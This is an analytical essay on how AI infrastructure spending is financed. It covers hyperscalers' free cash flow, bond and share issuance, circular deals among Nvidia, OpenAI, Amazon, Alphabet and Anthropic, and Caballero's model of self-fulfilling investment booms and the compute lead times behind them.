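### The hyperscalers' own cash runs short

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. The projection extrapolated both trends, and the crossover fell anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter depending on the start date used for the cash-flow trend.

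The companies reached the crossover at the early end of that range. Advisor Perspectives reports that their combined capex began to exceed operating cash flow by the second quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) puts their capex for the first nine months of 2026 at $556.9 billion and their operating cash flow at $542.9 billion. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in that data, which begins in 2011. In the first nine months of 2025, the same companies had $143.5 billion of operating cash flow left after capex.

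The table compares Epoch AI's date for each company with its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex). The quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese review of the results. The Oracle entry comes from The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

| Company | Crossover on Epoch AI's trend | Reported free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
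| Oracle | Already crossed by June 2026 | Negative in fiscal 2026 |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion in Q3 2026 |
| Alphabet | Around Q1 2027 | −$9.1 billion in Q3 2026 |
| Meta | Around Q3 2027 | −$2.1 billion in Q3 2026 |
| Microsoft | Around Q3 2028 | +$18.6 billion in Q3 2026 |

The extrapolation was about right for the total but too optimistic for Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier than projected. Alphabet's third-quarter shortfall was partly due to a $5.2 billion European Union fine, but its free cash flow would have been negative without the fine. The rating agency S&P Global, whose forecast 王 cites, expects six large AI spenders, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only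 by 2029.

Shareholders have already paid for some of this through smaller buybacks, which the five companies cut by 83%, to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ehsan. The companies also paid $37 billion in dividends, so in total they needed $64.6 billion from savings, loans or new shares. That equals only about 12% of their capex, and operating cash flow could have paid for the rest.

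Outside money matters much more to the growth of spending than to its level. According to a Reuters analysis summarized by The Next Web, the five companies' annual capex is expected to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion. More than a third of the increase in capex would therefore have to come from other sources. If lenders and shareholders lost confidence, the hyperscalers could keep up most of their current spending but would struggle to keep increasing it at this pace.

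### Bonds and Alphabet's share sale

Bonds have supplied most of the extra money so far. According to Advisor Perspectives, the five hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, equal to about a third of their capital spending, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. The price of insuring their debt against default has risen, so lenders have begun to charge for the added risk.

Lenders treat the five very differently. Oracle's capex reached 174% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, up from 47% four years earlier. Its credit rating is one notch above junk, and it plans to raise another $45 billion to $50 billion. Since many funds cannot hold junk bonds, a small change in lenders' opinion of Oracle could greatly change how much it can borrow. Microsoft can still pay for its data centers from its operating cash flow, but on October 29, 2026, it sold $25 billion of bonds,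 its first sale in US dollars since 2017.

Alphabet went further and sold shares. On June 1, 2026, it announced plans to raise $80 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Alphabet (2026) told investors that demand for its AI services exceeded supply, and that capex would reach $180 billion to $190 billion that year and rise significantly in 2027. Buyers wanted more than the $30 billion of securities that banks were offering, so Alphabet increased that part to about $35 billion and the expected total to about $85 billion.

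The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* (2026) calls this the largest equity offering in history, ahead of the $70 billion that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras raised in 2010. The amount available for data centers was smaller. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026), an account by Alphabet's lawyers, lists the parts after the banks had used their options to buy more:

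| Part of the offering | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold through banks | 20.7 |
| Preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares | 19.3 |
| Shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 |
| Shares that Alphabet may sell gradually on the market | 40 |

Alphabet intended the gradual $40 billion program mainly to change how it meets the taxes due on employees' share awards. The rest of the sale, about $50 billion, equals a little over a quarter of the capex Alphabet then planned for the year. Without the program, the sale would have fallen short of Petrobras's record.

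Alphabet sold shares in June even though it did not have to. It had generated $174 billion of operating cash over the previous year and held $127 billion in cash and securities against about $100 billion of debt. In Baker and colleagues' model, a company in that position never issues shares it considers undervalued. The sale therefore suggests that Alphabet's managers were content with the share price, and that investors' optimism influenced at least how the company paid for the data centers.

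It is less clear that the share price influenced how many data centers they planned. At the end of October, Alphabet was worth about $3.47 trillion, so selling $50 billion of new shares would have diluted existing owners by about 1.4%. If the share price had halved, the same sale would have diluted them by 2.9%. That difference is hardly enough to make a profitable data center unprofitable.

A lab is much more exposed to investors' expectations. Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, describes an OpenAI funding round of more than $100 billion that valued the company at about $730 billion before the new money. New investors putting in $100 billion at that valuation would own 12% of OpenAI. At half the valuation, they would own about 22%, though they might not invest at all. Labs also make plans that assume future funding. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Committed $35 Billion to Compute*,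 reported in September that Anthropic had taken on a $35 billion computing obligation before raising the money to meet it.

### How Nvidia's money reaches Nvidia

Some of the labs' money comes from the companies that sell them computing. In September 2025, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, or about $10 billion per stage if the stages were equal. OpenAI would spend the money on power and on data centers that need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would record the chip sales as revenue, which would support the share price and profits that let it finance the next stage.

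The plan changed several times over the following year. In December 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies had not completed a definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). Two months later, chief executive Jensen Huang said that the $100 billion was "never a commitment" and that Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately (Fortune, 2026). Il Sole 24 Ore then reported that Nvidia was close to replacing the plan with a $30 billion investment in a larger OpenAI funding round.

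In July 2026, Nvidia was considering guaranteeing $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in southern Ohio. Its shares fell 4.5% on the morning of the news, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The agreement the companies signed in August capped Nvidia's obligation at $105 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (2026). The fall in Nvidia's shares may have contributed to the lower figure, but the $250 billion was only a reported proposal.

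Circular financing is harder to see when Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's borrowing than when it invests in OpenAI, because Nvidia hands over no money at first. Lenders provide the cash because they trust Nvidia to pay if OpenAI cannot. Nvidia's credit, however, depends heavily on sales to AI companies. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose chip sales and have to honor its guarantee at the same time.

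News reports in September 2025 put the letter of intent at $100 billion, but five months later Huang would not call it a commitment. Such announcements can affect share prices long before any money moves, so adding them up overstates how much capital the industry has recycled.

### Recycled capital and outside demand

Suppose a lab raises $10 billion from a cloud company and $10 billion from pension funds, earns $10 billion from its users, and spends all $30 billion on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $30 billion of revenue. Of that, $10 billion is its own money coming back, and another $10 billion is new to the industry but would stop coming if the pension funds lost confidence. Only the $10 billion from users reflects demand that does not depend directly on investors' opinion of AI.

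Amazon and Alphabet both have this kind of relationship with Anthropic, which buys computing from them. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) counts investments in Anthropic of $8 billion from Amazon in 2023 and 2024, then another $5 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Alphabet in 2026. He argues that the backing of two huge companies also made other investors more willing to fund Anthropic.

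The direct effect on Amazon's sales has been limited. Amazon's cloud division had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so even if Anthropic had spent the entire $13 billion there, that would have been less than a third of that quarter's revenue. The indirect effect could be much larger, but nobody can measure it without knowing which investors would have stayed away.

Newer arrangements involve more money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes worth $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full amount were outstanding for three years, Anthropic would owe about $54 billion. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets. Such a condition makes the feedback loop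 part of a contract, because some of Anthropic's money for computing would depend on its sales.

The investments also affect the suppliers' own accounts. Amazon holds convertible notes in Anthropic that entitle it to a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors values the notes at $152.8 billion at the listing price. That price was $9 a share above the middle of the original range, which added $16.6 billion to the notes' value, more than the $13 billion that Amazon had invested by Dean Baker's count. Such holdings can also reduce profits. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its holdings of other companies' securities in the third quarter of 2026, which contributed to the disappointing profit that it reported before its shares fell almost 13%.

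One defense of these deals is that suppliers in many industries finance their customers (Fortune, 2025). Dean Baker also sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising startup that is its customer. If the startup succeeds, the supplier profits from both the sales and the shares. The arrangement becomes a problem when investors treat the sales as independent evidence of demand.

The companies' main defense of their spending is that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Alphabet reported that 75% of its cloud customers used its AI products, and that over 375 of them had each processed more than a trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the past year. With that many customers, they cannot all be AI labs funded by Google. But token counts do not show how much customers pay, and some of the largest customers may also depend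 on investors.

Contracts for future services are a weaker defense. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet recorded, and Alphabet's cloud backlog stood at $462 billion in March 2026. Contracts with banks or retailers are good evidence of outside demand, but a contract with an AI lab is worth only as much as the lab can earn or raise by the time payment is due.

### Why executives may spend more than they expect to need

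The managers of a company that can easily raise money may choose a budget larger than their own best forecast would justify. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a reason when he said that for Alphabet "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," in remarks collected in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*.

Simple arithmetic shows how far this can stretch a budget. Let U be the cost of having built too little if demand booms, O the cost of having built too much if it doesn't, and p the probability of a boom. Expanding is worthwhile when:

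pU > (1 − p)O, or p > O/(O + U)

If underinvesting would cost a company four times as much as overinvesting, it should expand whenever it thinks a boom is more than 20% likely. It might therefore reasonably build for a boom that it does not expect. In that case, Wachter and Wachter, who infer managers' optimism from capex, would overestimate that optimism.

Pichai thinks O is small because the infrastructure has a long life and many uses. This argument is more convincing for buildings and power connections than for chips. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. At that rate, a company that buys chips three years too early loses more than half of what it paid.

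Competition makes U larger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that competition among companies, and with what he called authoritarian adversaries, creates "a lot of pressure to push things." He included Anthropic among the companies at risk of overextending themselves. When a company builds too little, much of the business it loses goes to rivals, so the industry as a whole doesn't lose it. Each company can therefore have a good reason to expand even when all of them together are building too much.

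Executives tend to see this risk more clearly in other companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was worried about "the world's compute buildout plans" but not about OpenAI's, and that he expected the company to use its computing power very profitably. Amazon's Andy Jassy has denied that AI is in a bubble and expects attractive returns, "at least for Amazon." Both have an interest in reassuring the people who finance their companies. Amodei's admission is more informative because it was not in his company's interest.

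Investors may also base their expectations on executives' plans. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web. In January, guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already totaled at least $640 billion by Fitzgerald's count. The two January figures may not cover the same spending, but the gap suggests that analysts were catching up with the companies' plans, whereas in a simple account of reflexivity, budgets follow forecasts.

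Founders who control their companies have the most freedom to ignore investors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him control of shareholder votes. When asked in April 2026 about the return on Meta's AI spending, he said that was "a very technical question." He had spoken more openly about the dangers in September 2025, when he described how earlier infrastructure booms ended: "people take on too much debt, and then you hit some blip."

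A founder who controls the votes can still face a higher cost of capital. Meta's shares fell 7% in a day in October 2026, after the company raised the lower end of its spending guidance and said it would continue to invest aggressively. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Buyers of these shares would have no say over the budget, but they could still demand a lower price. Meta does not need their money yet, because it has more than $82 billion in cash and securities. That is enough to cover a shortfall like the third quarter's for almost ten years, but for much less time if capex keeps growing faster than cash flow.

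## Models of self-fulfilling growth and sudden collapse

The loop gain determines how much the hyperscalers' growing need for outside money matters. It is the share of an initial change in spending that comes back as further spending after one pass through the feedback loop. If the gain is close to 1, investors' moods can account for most of the spending trend.

### Loop gain

Suppose that companies spend an extra $10 billion for a reason that has nothing to do with investors' confidence, such as a tax break. The extra computing improves the next models, investors become more optimistic, and the money they supply pays for more computing. With a loop gain of k, the first trip round the feedback adds 10k billion dollars, the next adds 10k² billion, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the additions shrink and the total is:

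10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = 10/(1 − k)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original $10 billion, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The multiplier is much more sensitive to the gain when the gain is high. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the multiplier from 5 to 10.

The same factor multiplies spending cuts. With a gain of 0.9, a disappointment that makes companies cut $10 billion eventually reduces total spending by $100 billion. If the loop is strong enough for a modest improvement in AI to have set off a huge boom, a modest setback could also end it.

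The full effect takes many trips around the feedback loop. With a gain of 0.9, spending takes six trips to reach half of its eventual total. If every trip had to wait for a new data center, which takes about two years to build, that would be 12 years. Share prices and announcements move faster than construction, so part of the effect would come sooner.

If the gain k is above 1, each addition is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. With a gain of 1.2, the first $10 billion brings in $12 billion, then $14.4 billion, and the tenth trip around the loop alone adds $62 billion. The formula gives minus $50 billion, a meaningless result here. No real industry can grow like this for long, because it runs short of money, chips or customers, and the gain falls.

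*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes a similar change of behavior in a model that combines investment with the spread of a new technology through a network. The simulated economy is stable when investment is weak and the technology spreads slowly. Above a critical strength, it goes through irregular booms and busts, whether the network's connections are spread fairly evenly or concentrated in a few hubs. The paper concludes from this that an AI downturn is plausible, but does not predict when one would come.

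Nobody can measure k directly from spending data. It is the product of the responses at each link, so three fairly strong links can still give a moderate gain. If an extra dollar of spending raised the profits investors expect by 90 cents, investors supplied 80 cents for each extra dollar of expected profit, and companies spent 70 cents of each dollar supplied, k would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Baker and colleagues' work on share prices and investment is relevant to only part of that chain and covers companies from before 2000.

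### Low, middle and high capital

The gain may also change as capital accumulates. If it is below 1 when there is little AI capital, above 1 over a middle range and below 1 again when there is a lot, an economy can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model with this property. In the June 11, 2026 version, Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that people who ask whether AI shares are a bubble overlook a third possibility, that investors are paying too much but their mistake will leave the economy with permanently more capital.

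The first part of the model links investment to share prices through Tobin's q, the market value of capital relative to its replacement cost:

growth rate of capital = ψ log q − δ

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to q. Caballero sets ψ at 0.4 and δ at 5% a year for the paper's diagrams. Capital then holds steady when q is about 1.13, grows by 2.3% a year when q is 1.2, and shrinks by 5% a year when q is 1.

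Conventional machines earn less as companies add more of them, because the number of workers who can use them is limited. AI capital can do workers' tasks, so adding it is like adding workers, and conventional machines stay as productive. In the model, the return on capital therefore falls at first, stays flat while companies deploy AI, and falls again once AI reaches a limit set by data, computing or organization.

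The last part concerns what return the owners of capital will accept. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Capital owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they save more as they get richer and settle for a lower return. In the long run, with W for their wealth, that return is:

R = ρ/(1 + θW)

Caballero uses values of 7% for ρ, which measures impatience, and 1 for θ, which measures the desire for wealth. With these values, owners with a wealth of 1 want a return of 3.5%, while owners with a wealth of 2 accept 2.3%. AI strengthens this effect because it moves income from workers to owners.

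The economy can rest wherever capital earns just enough to cover its wear and the return that owners want:

return on capital = q̄ × [δ + ρ/(1 + θq̄K)]

K is the capital stock, and q̄ is the value of q, about 1.13, at which K stays constant. Because the return on capital has a flat stretch while the right-hand side keeps falling, the two sides can be equal at three levels of K, which are the model's steady states. Solving the equation with the June values gives the following results.

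| Steady state | Total capital | AI's share of capital | Return owners accept | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.15 | 0% | 3.0% | 67% |
| Middle | 1.28 | 5% | 2.9% | 65% |
| High | 1.51 | 11% | 2.6% | 62% |

The low and high states are stable. If the economy has slightly more capital than in the low state, the return on capital drops below what owners want, investment falls and the extra capital wears away. The loop gain, k, is below 1 here. Around the middle state, extra capital makes owners richer and more willing to hold capital without reducing the return, so a small increase leads to further increases. The middle state is therefore a threshold, and an economy that passes it can go on to the high state without further help.

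The flat stretch in the return on capital makes three steady states possible, but only if owners also accept a lower return as they get richer. If θ were zero, they would want 7% at any level of wealth, the right-hand side would be constant, and there would be only one steady state.

All three states have the same q, 1.13. The high state has more capital than the low one, but the market does not value each unit of it more highly. Any q above 1.13 is therefore temporary in this model, however well AI turns out.

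### Why a high price is not enough

In the June version, Caballero shows that rational investors, meaning those who correctly forecast what capital will earn, cannot move the economy from the low state to the high one just by all expecting it. This rules out a self-fulfilling path in which that expectation leads investors to bid up the price of capital and companies to build in response.

Payouts and price gains have to justify a high price at every moment on the path to the high state, including the early years when there is still little capital. High prices also direct output into investment, which leaves owners less to consume. If the economy starts in the low state, rational investors can sustain only the price that keeps it there. Any other price eventually drives consumption to zero or breaks another rule of the model.

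With the June values and a q of 1.2, owners would have to cut their consumption by about nine tenths to pay for the investment. At a q of about 1.21, they would consume nothing. Capital therefore cannot grow faster than about 2.5% a year, so the 11% growth needed to get from the low state to the middle one takes more than four years.

The proof also requires that the price path leading to the high state not extend back to the low one. Caballero checks this numerically for the values used in the diagrams but does not prove it for all values. The claim that rational investors cannot reach the high state is therefore established only for that example and for economies that resemble it.

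### The race between belief and capital

Overoptimistic investors can get further. If they overestimate what capital earns each year by an amount x, the perceived excess return, the price of capital rises and companies build faster. Each level of capital has a minimum x that makes the path to the high state look worthwhile. This minimum falls to zero once capital reaches the middle state, because from there even rational investors will continue to the high state.

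The belief fades in the meantime. Caballero assumes that investors see noisy evidence about returns and update their estimate as a good statistician would. Their beliefs are extrapolative, which means that they expect what they have seen to continue. At every moment they price capital as if their current estimate would last forever, even though they will go on revising it. If the true excess return is zero and chance plays no part, the estimate after t years is:

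x(t) = x0/(1 + h0·t)

The initial belief is x0, and h0 is the initial speed of learning, which is high when investors start out unsure of their estimate or when the evidence is clear. The belief takes 1/h0 years to halve and then fades more slowly, because investors give each new piece of evidence less weight as evidence accumulates.

The boom succeeds if capital reaches the middle state before the belief drops below the threshold. In an invented example, investors start by overestimating returns by 6 percentage points, and the threshold for keeping the boom going starts at 5 points and falls by one point a year.

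| Years | Belief still needed | Belief if h0 = 0.1 | Belief if h0 = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The belief stays well above the threshold for all five years when h0 is 0.1, but when h0 is 0.6 it drops below the threshold after about seven months and the boom collapses. The dividing line is an h0 of about 0.48, at which the belief takes just over two years to halve.

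By year 3, the fast-fading belief in the table is above the threshold again, but the boom would not resume. In the model, the threshold falls only when companies install more capital, and they stop expanding after the collapse at seven months. The steady decline of one point a year is a simplification that holds only while companies keep building.

For the same reason, a stronger belief raises q more, which speeds up construction and lowers the threshold sooner. The example leaves out this effect. A belief barely above the threshold hardly raises q. In the July 2026 revision, Caballero derives a formula for the threshold. The threshold stays level until companies begin to deploy AI, then falls in a straight line as capital grows. With the June values, it starts at only about 0.3 percentage points, so the example's 5 points are far larger than anything in the paper's diagrams.

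How long a belief lasts matters as much as how strong it is. In the invented example, a belief of 10 points with an h0 of 2 drops below the threshold after about eight months, while a belief of 6 points with an h0 of 0.1 lasts to the end. The July version proves that above a certain speed of learning, no initial belief that the model permits can succeed.

Prices eventually fall whether or not the boom succeeds. If capital has passed the middle state, Caballero finds that q can fall gradually to its normal level while the capital stock keeps growing. If capital has not passed that state, the path investors expected is no longer possible. Companies cannot undo their construction overnight, so the whole adjustment comes through a sudden drop in price. The extra capital then wears out over the following years, and the economy returns to the low state.

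Wages never fall below their starting level in either case, so the owners of capital bear the losses. During the boom they consume less to pay for new capital, and they earn less than they expected. If they start out optimistic enough, they can end up worse off even when the economy reaches the high state. Reaching that state also takes more initial optimism than it would if their beliefs stayed constant, because contrary evidence makes them less optimistic.

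The model predicts that interest rates rise while the boom absorbs funds and fall only later, when richer owners are saving more. This prediction is hard to test. In the July version, Caballero treats the fall in long-term bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi measured around AI model releases as consistent with low rates in the high state. This is weak support, because yields may have fallen for several other reasons.

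### From coordinated optimism to a mistake

Caballero reached the opposite conclusion about rational investors in earlier versions of the same paper. In the December 2025 draft, Caballero answered "both yes and no" to whether AI valuations are a bubble. The economy had the same low and high states, but self-fulfilling expectations determined which one it reached. If investors were collectively optimistic, prices jumped, companies built and deployed AI, owners grew richer, and interest rates fell until the initial jump in prices looked justified. Caballero explicitly said high valuations were not a sign of irrational exuberance.

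This required AI capacity to be neither too easy nor too hard to build. If it were very easy, companies would add capital so quickly that its price could never rise far above its cost. If it were very hard, the price of capital would have to be implausibly high to pay for a rapid expansion. Between these extremes, a rational path led from the low state to the high one.

The same freedom to choose made the boom fragile. In Caballero's January 2026 version, a loss of confidence sets off a crash even if nothing else about the economy has changed. Investors expect less capital in the future, so prices fall, companies stop building, and there ends up being less capital. The drafts of February and May 13 keep this account, and in the February draft Caballero calls such booms "rational but fragile".

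By June 11 the model no longer had that path. A likely reason is that its treatment of consumption changed. Earlier drafts approximated consumption with a rule that depended only on owners' wealth. In June, Caballero calculated it as owners' income minus their spending on investment, which makes a long boom at high prices much more costly for them. The July revision and Caballero's abstract as of November 2026 keep the June conclusion.

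The two accounts describe different kinds of reflexivity. The early drafts are close to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because optimistic investors are right as long as enough others agree with them, and those who hold on earn the returns they expected. In the June version, which is closer to Soros's account of a bubble, investors are wrong about returns throughout, and their mistake matters because of what gets built as a result.

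They also differ on what would end a boom. If investors' agreement sustains it, a shift in mood can end it at any time without warning. In the June version, investors abandon the belief because returns keep falling short of it, so disappointing results are the warning sign. Once capital has passed the middle state, the economy does not fall back even if investors lose the belief completely.

In the early drafts, Caballero called the paper a "possibility argument" and did not claim that current valuations fit a model with rational investors. Between May and June, the paper's conclusion changed from saying that expectations alone can carry the economy to the high state to saying that they cannot, though the main ingredients barely changed. That reversal is a good reason to take his caution seriously. Every version supports the more modest finding that if prices affect investment and wealthier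 owners accept lower returns, an investment boom can have lasting effects but can also fail partway.

### How finely balanced the example is

Caballero describes the figures as illustrative and "not a calibration", so the model cannot show whether the actual economy has more than one steady state. In the example, capital grows by at most about 2.5% a year, and the high state has about a third more capital than the low one. A calibrated version would have to account for much faster building. The May draft cites an estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh that planned US data centers, including their power supply and equipment, could cost $8.2 trillion between 2026 and 2032, or about 2.8% of GDP a year.

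That draft also explains which changes can remove a steady state. The high state can disappear if capital becomes obsolete faster, government deficits grow or borrowing costs rise, because each of these raises the return that AI capital has to earn. It can also disappear if AI becomes less productive. If AI becomes more productive, the low state can disappear, and the economy then ends up with a lot of capital whatever investors believe. Solving the June equations shows that small changes can be enough.

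| Change to the June example | State that disappears |
|---|---|
| Capital wears out at 5.2% a year instead of 5% | High |
| Owners or lenders want an extra 0.2 percentage points | High |
| A unit of AI capital does 6% less work | High |
| A unit of AI capital does 4% more work | Low |

The margins are narrow partly because Caballero chose numbers to make the diagram clear. The July version shows that the high state is more secure when the economy has room for more AI capital. But the race between belief and capital occurs only if both the low and the high state exist, and evidence that AI investment responds to share prices would not be enough to show that they do.

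Borrowing costs show how easily real conditions could exceed these margins. Caballero mentions a Meta data-center deal whose debt paid at least one percentage point more than comparable Meta bonds. That premium is at least five times the increase that removes the high state in the example, although it applies to one deal, while the example raises the required return on all capital.

### Chips that wear out

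A depreciation rate of 5% is reasonable for an economy's buildings and machinery, but Wachter and Wachter's figure for AI equipment is 25%. An unused stock of capital takes more than 13 years to shrink by half at 5%, but less than two and a half years at 25%.

In the June example, AI makes up about 5% of all capital at the middle state. If AI capital lost 25% of its value each year and the rest lost 5%, the average loss would be about 6%, more than the 5.2% at which the high state disappears. Companies would also install AI capital only if it earned more. For the high state to survive, AI would have to be more productive than in the example.

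The rapid aging of chips also weakens the idea of a lasting legacy. To stay in the high state, companies would have to keep replacing their chips, so investors would have to keep believing that AI capital is worth the money long after the first round of construction.

### If spending also drives progress

The model leaves out how spending improves AI, the connection that most concerns AI labs. A new data center adds capacity but doesn't lead to better AI, because the amount of work that a unit of AI capital can do is fixed. Caballero also specifies that the evidence investors learn from is independent of how much capital companies install and what it costs. The model's feedback runs through prices, construction and the saving of capital owners.

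If AI capital instead became more productive as companies installed more of it, its return would rise during the deployment phase rather than stay flat. The middle state would occur at a lower level of capital, and the belief needed to reach it would shrink faster. If productivity rose enough, the low state would disappear and the economy would move to the high one even without optimism.

This could happen quickly because the margins in the example are very small. Epoch AI puts the improvement in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. If the work done by AI capital improved at that rate, it would pass the 4% mark in about a month. Economic usefulness may grow much more slowly than chip performance, and part of the improvement would come without extra spending. But the AI industry spends much of its money on improving AI's productivity, so a model that holds that productivity fixed is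 a poor guide to it.

Spending would also affect what investors learn. In the July version, Caballero gives a more general form of the belief equation, which allows the evidence to point to a true excess return μ. With chance left out, it becomes:

x(t) = (x0 + h0·μ·t)/(1 + h0·t)

The belief now moves toward μ instead of zero. In the invented example with an h0 of 0.6, the boom collapsed after seven months when μ was zero. If better models produced just one of the six points that investors expected (μ = 1), the belief would stay above the threshold throughout, though only narrowly. If results were slightly below the normal return (μ = −1), the boom would collapse after about five months.

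Making progress depend on spending would thus raise the loop gain. This would hold in downturns as well as booms, because a funding cut would slow progress and lower μ. Scaling laws limit the effect, since each extra billion buys less progress as budgets grow. The gain could therefore be above 1 early in a boom and fall below 1 later, even if investors responded just as strongly to good results.

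## How delays between spending and results cause overshoot

Investors judge AI spending by its results, but the results they can see come from earlier spending. In an early 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's Dario Amodei illustrated this with round numbers. A model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion overall. But the company also spends $10 billion this year on training the next model. Its accounts for the year show a $7 billion loss because they combine sales from the smaller model with the cost of training a much larger one.

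The old model's profit is weak evidence that the $10 billion will pay off. If returns are worse at the larger scale, investors find out only when the new model reaches customers, and by then the company may have committed to a $100 billion model. Spending can therefore overshoot and keep rising past the level its returns justify.

The amount of money at stake depends on how fast spending grows and on the lead time, the time between deciding to build computing capacity and having models in use that run on it. If spending grows by a factor g each year and the lead time is L years, the share of all past spending that has not yet produced results is:

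1 − g^(−L)

If spending doubles every year and takes one year to produce results, half of all spending to date is too recent to have produced any. With a two-year lead time, the share is three quarters. If spending grew by only 20% a year, the share for two years would be 31%. The five hyperscalers are close to the doubling case. Of the roughly $1.67 trillion of capex in Wachter and Wachter's table for 2022 to 2026, 68% falls in 2025 and 2026.

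### Investing in stages

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that long lead times would slow the growth of compute. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold increase at once. In one economic model, GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls that result dubious because real investors do not know how much scaling will earn. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

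Investors are more likely to expand in stages than to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next one. If the first stage fails, they lose about 1% of what a failed thousandfold expansion would have cost. But each stage takes longer than the one before, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build.

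| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory (fab) | $30 billion | 2 years |
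| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Going from $30 million to $300 billion adds four to five years of lead time, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. Individual projects vary widely. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion, which is at least five times as large by power use, has a lead time of four to five years.

Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI, which it estimated had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would reach that size around 2035. The increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is about 1.8 tenfold steps, which by itself lengthens the lead time by less than two years, but the total delay is larger because delays accumulate from one stage to the next. On this forecast, average growth falls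 from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold a year.

The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. Epoch AI put OpenAI's annual compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025. At the old growth rate, it would have reached about $29 billion a year later, but OpenAI's president put the figure for 2026 at $50 billion. Growth in the hyperscalers' capex also sped up in 2026. Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity that year and that the amount was roughly tripling each year.

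Growth in training compute is a poor test of the argument, because Epoch AI expected labs to keep increasing it fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their computers for training. The forecast was about a lab's total compute, which the spending figures suggest grew faster than before. The 2035 date could still be right, because the longest lead times, those for new fabs, matter only at a scale that no single lab has reached.

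The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that investors wait for results before spending more. Long lead times slow spending only if they do. But labs have signed contracts for computing that will arrive years from now, even though no one can yet know what it will earn. If investors don't wait, long lead times leave more money at risk when returns disappoint.

Epoch AI anticipated part of this objection. It noted that better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, might let investors predict returns before a model reaches customers. It also listed ways to shorten lead times, such as applying for permits before securing funding, spending heavily on faster construction, or automating the work. It cautioned that each tenfold increase might add only four months instead of eight, although its main estimate is about a year. The size of the effect is therefore very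 uncertain, and Epoch AI claimed confidence only in its direction.

### A market of unknown size

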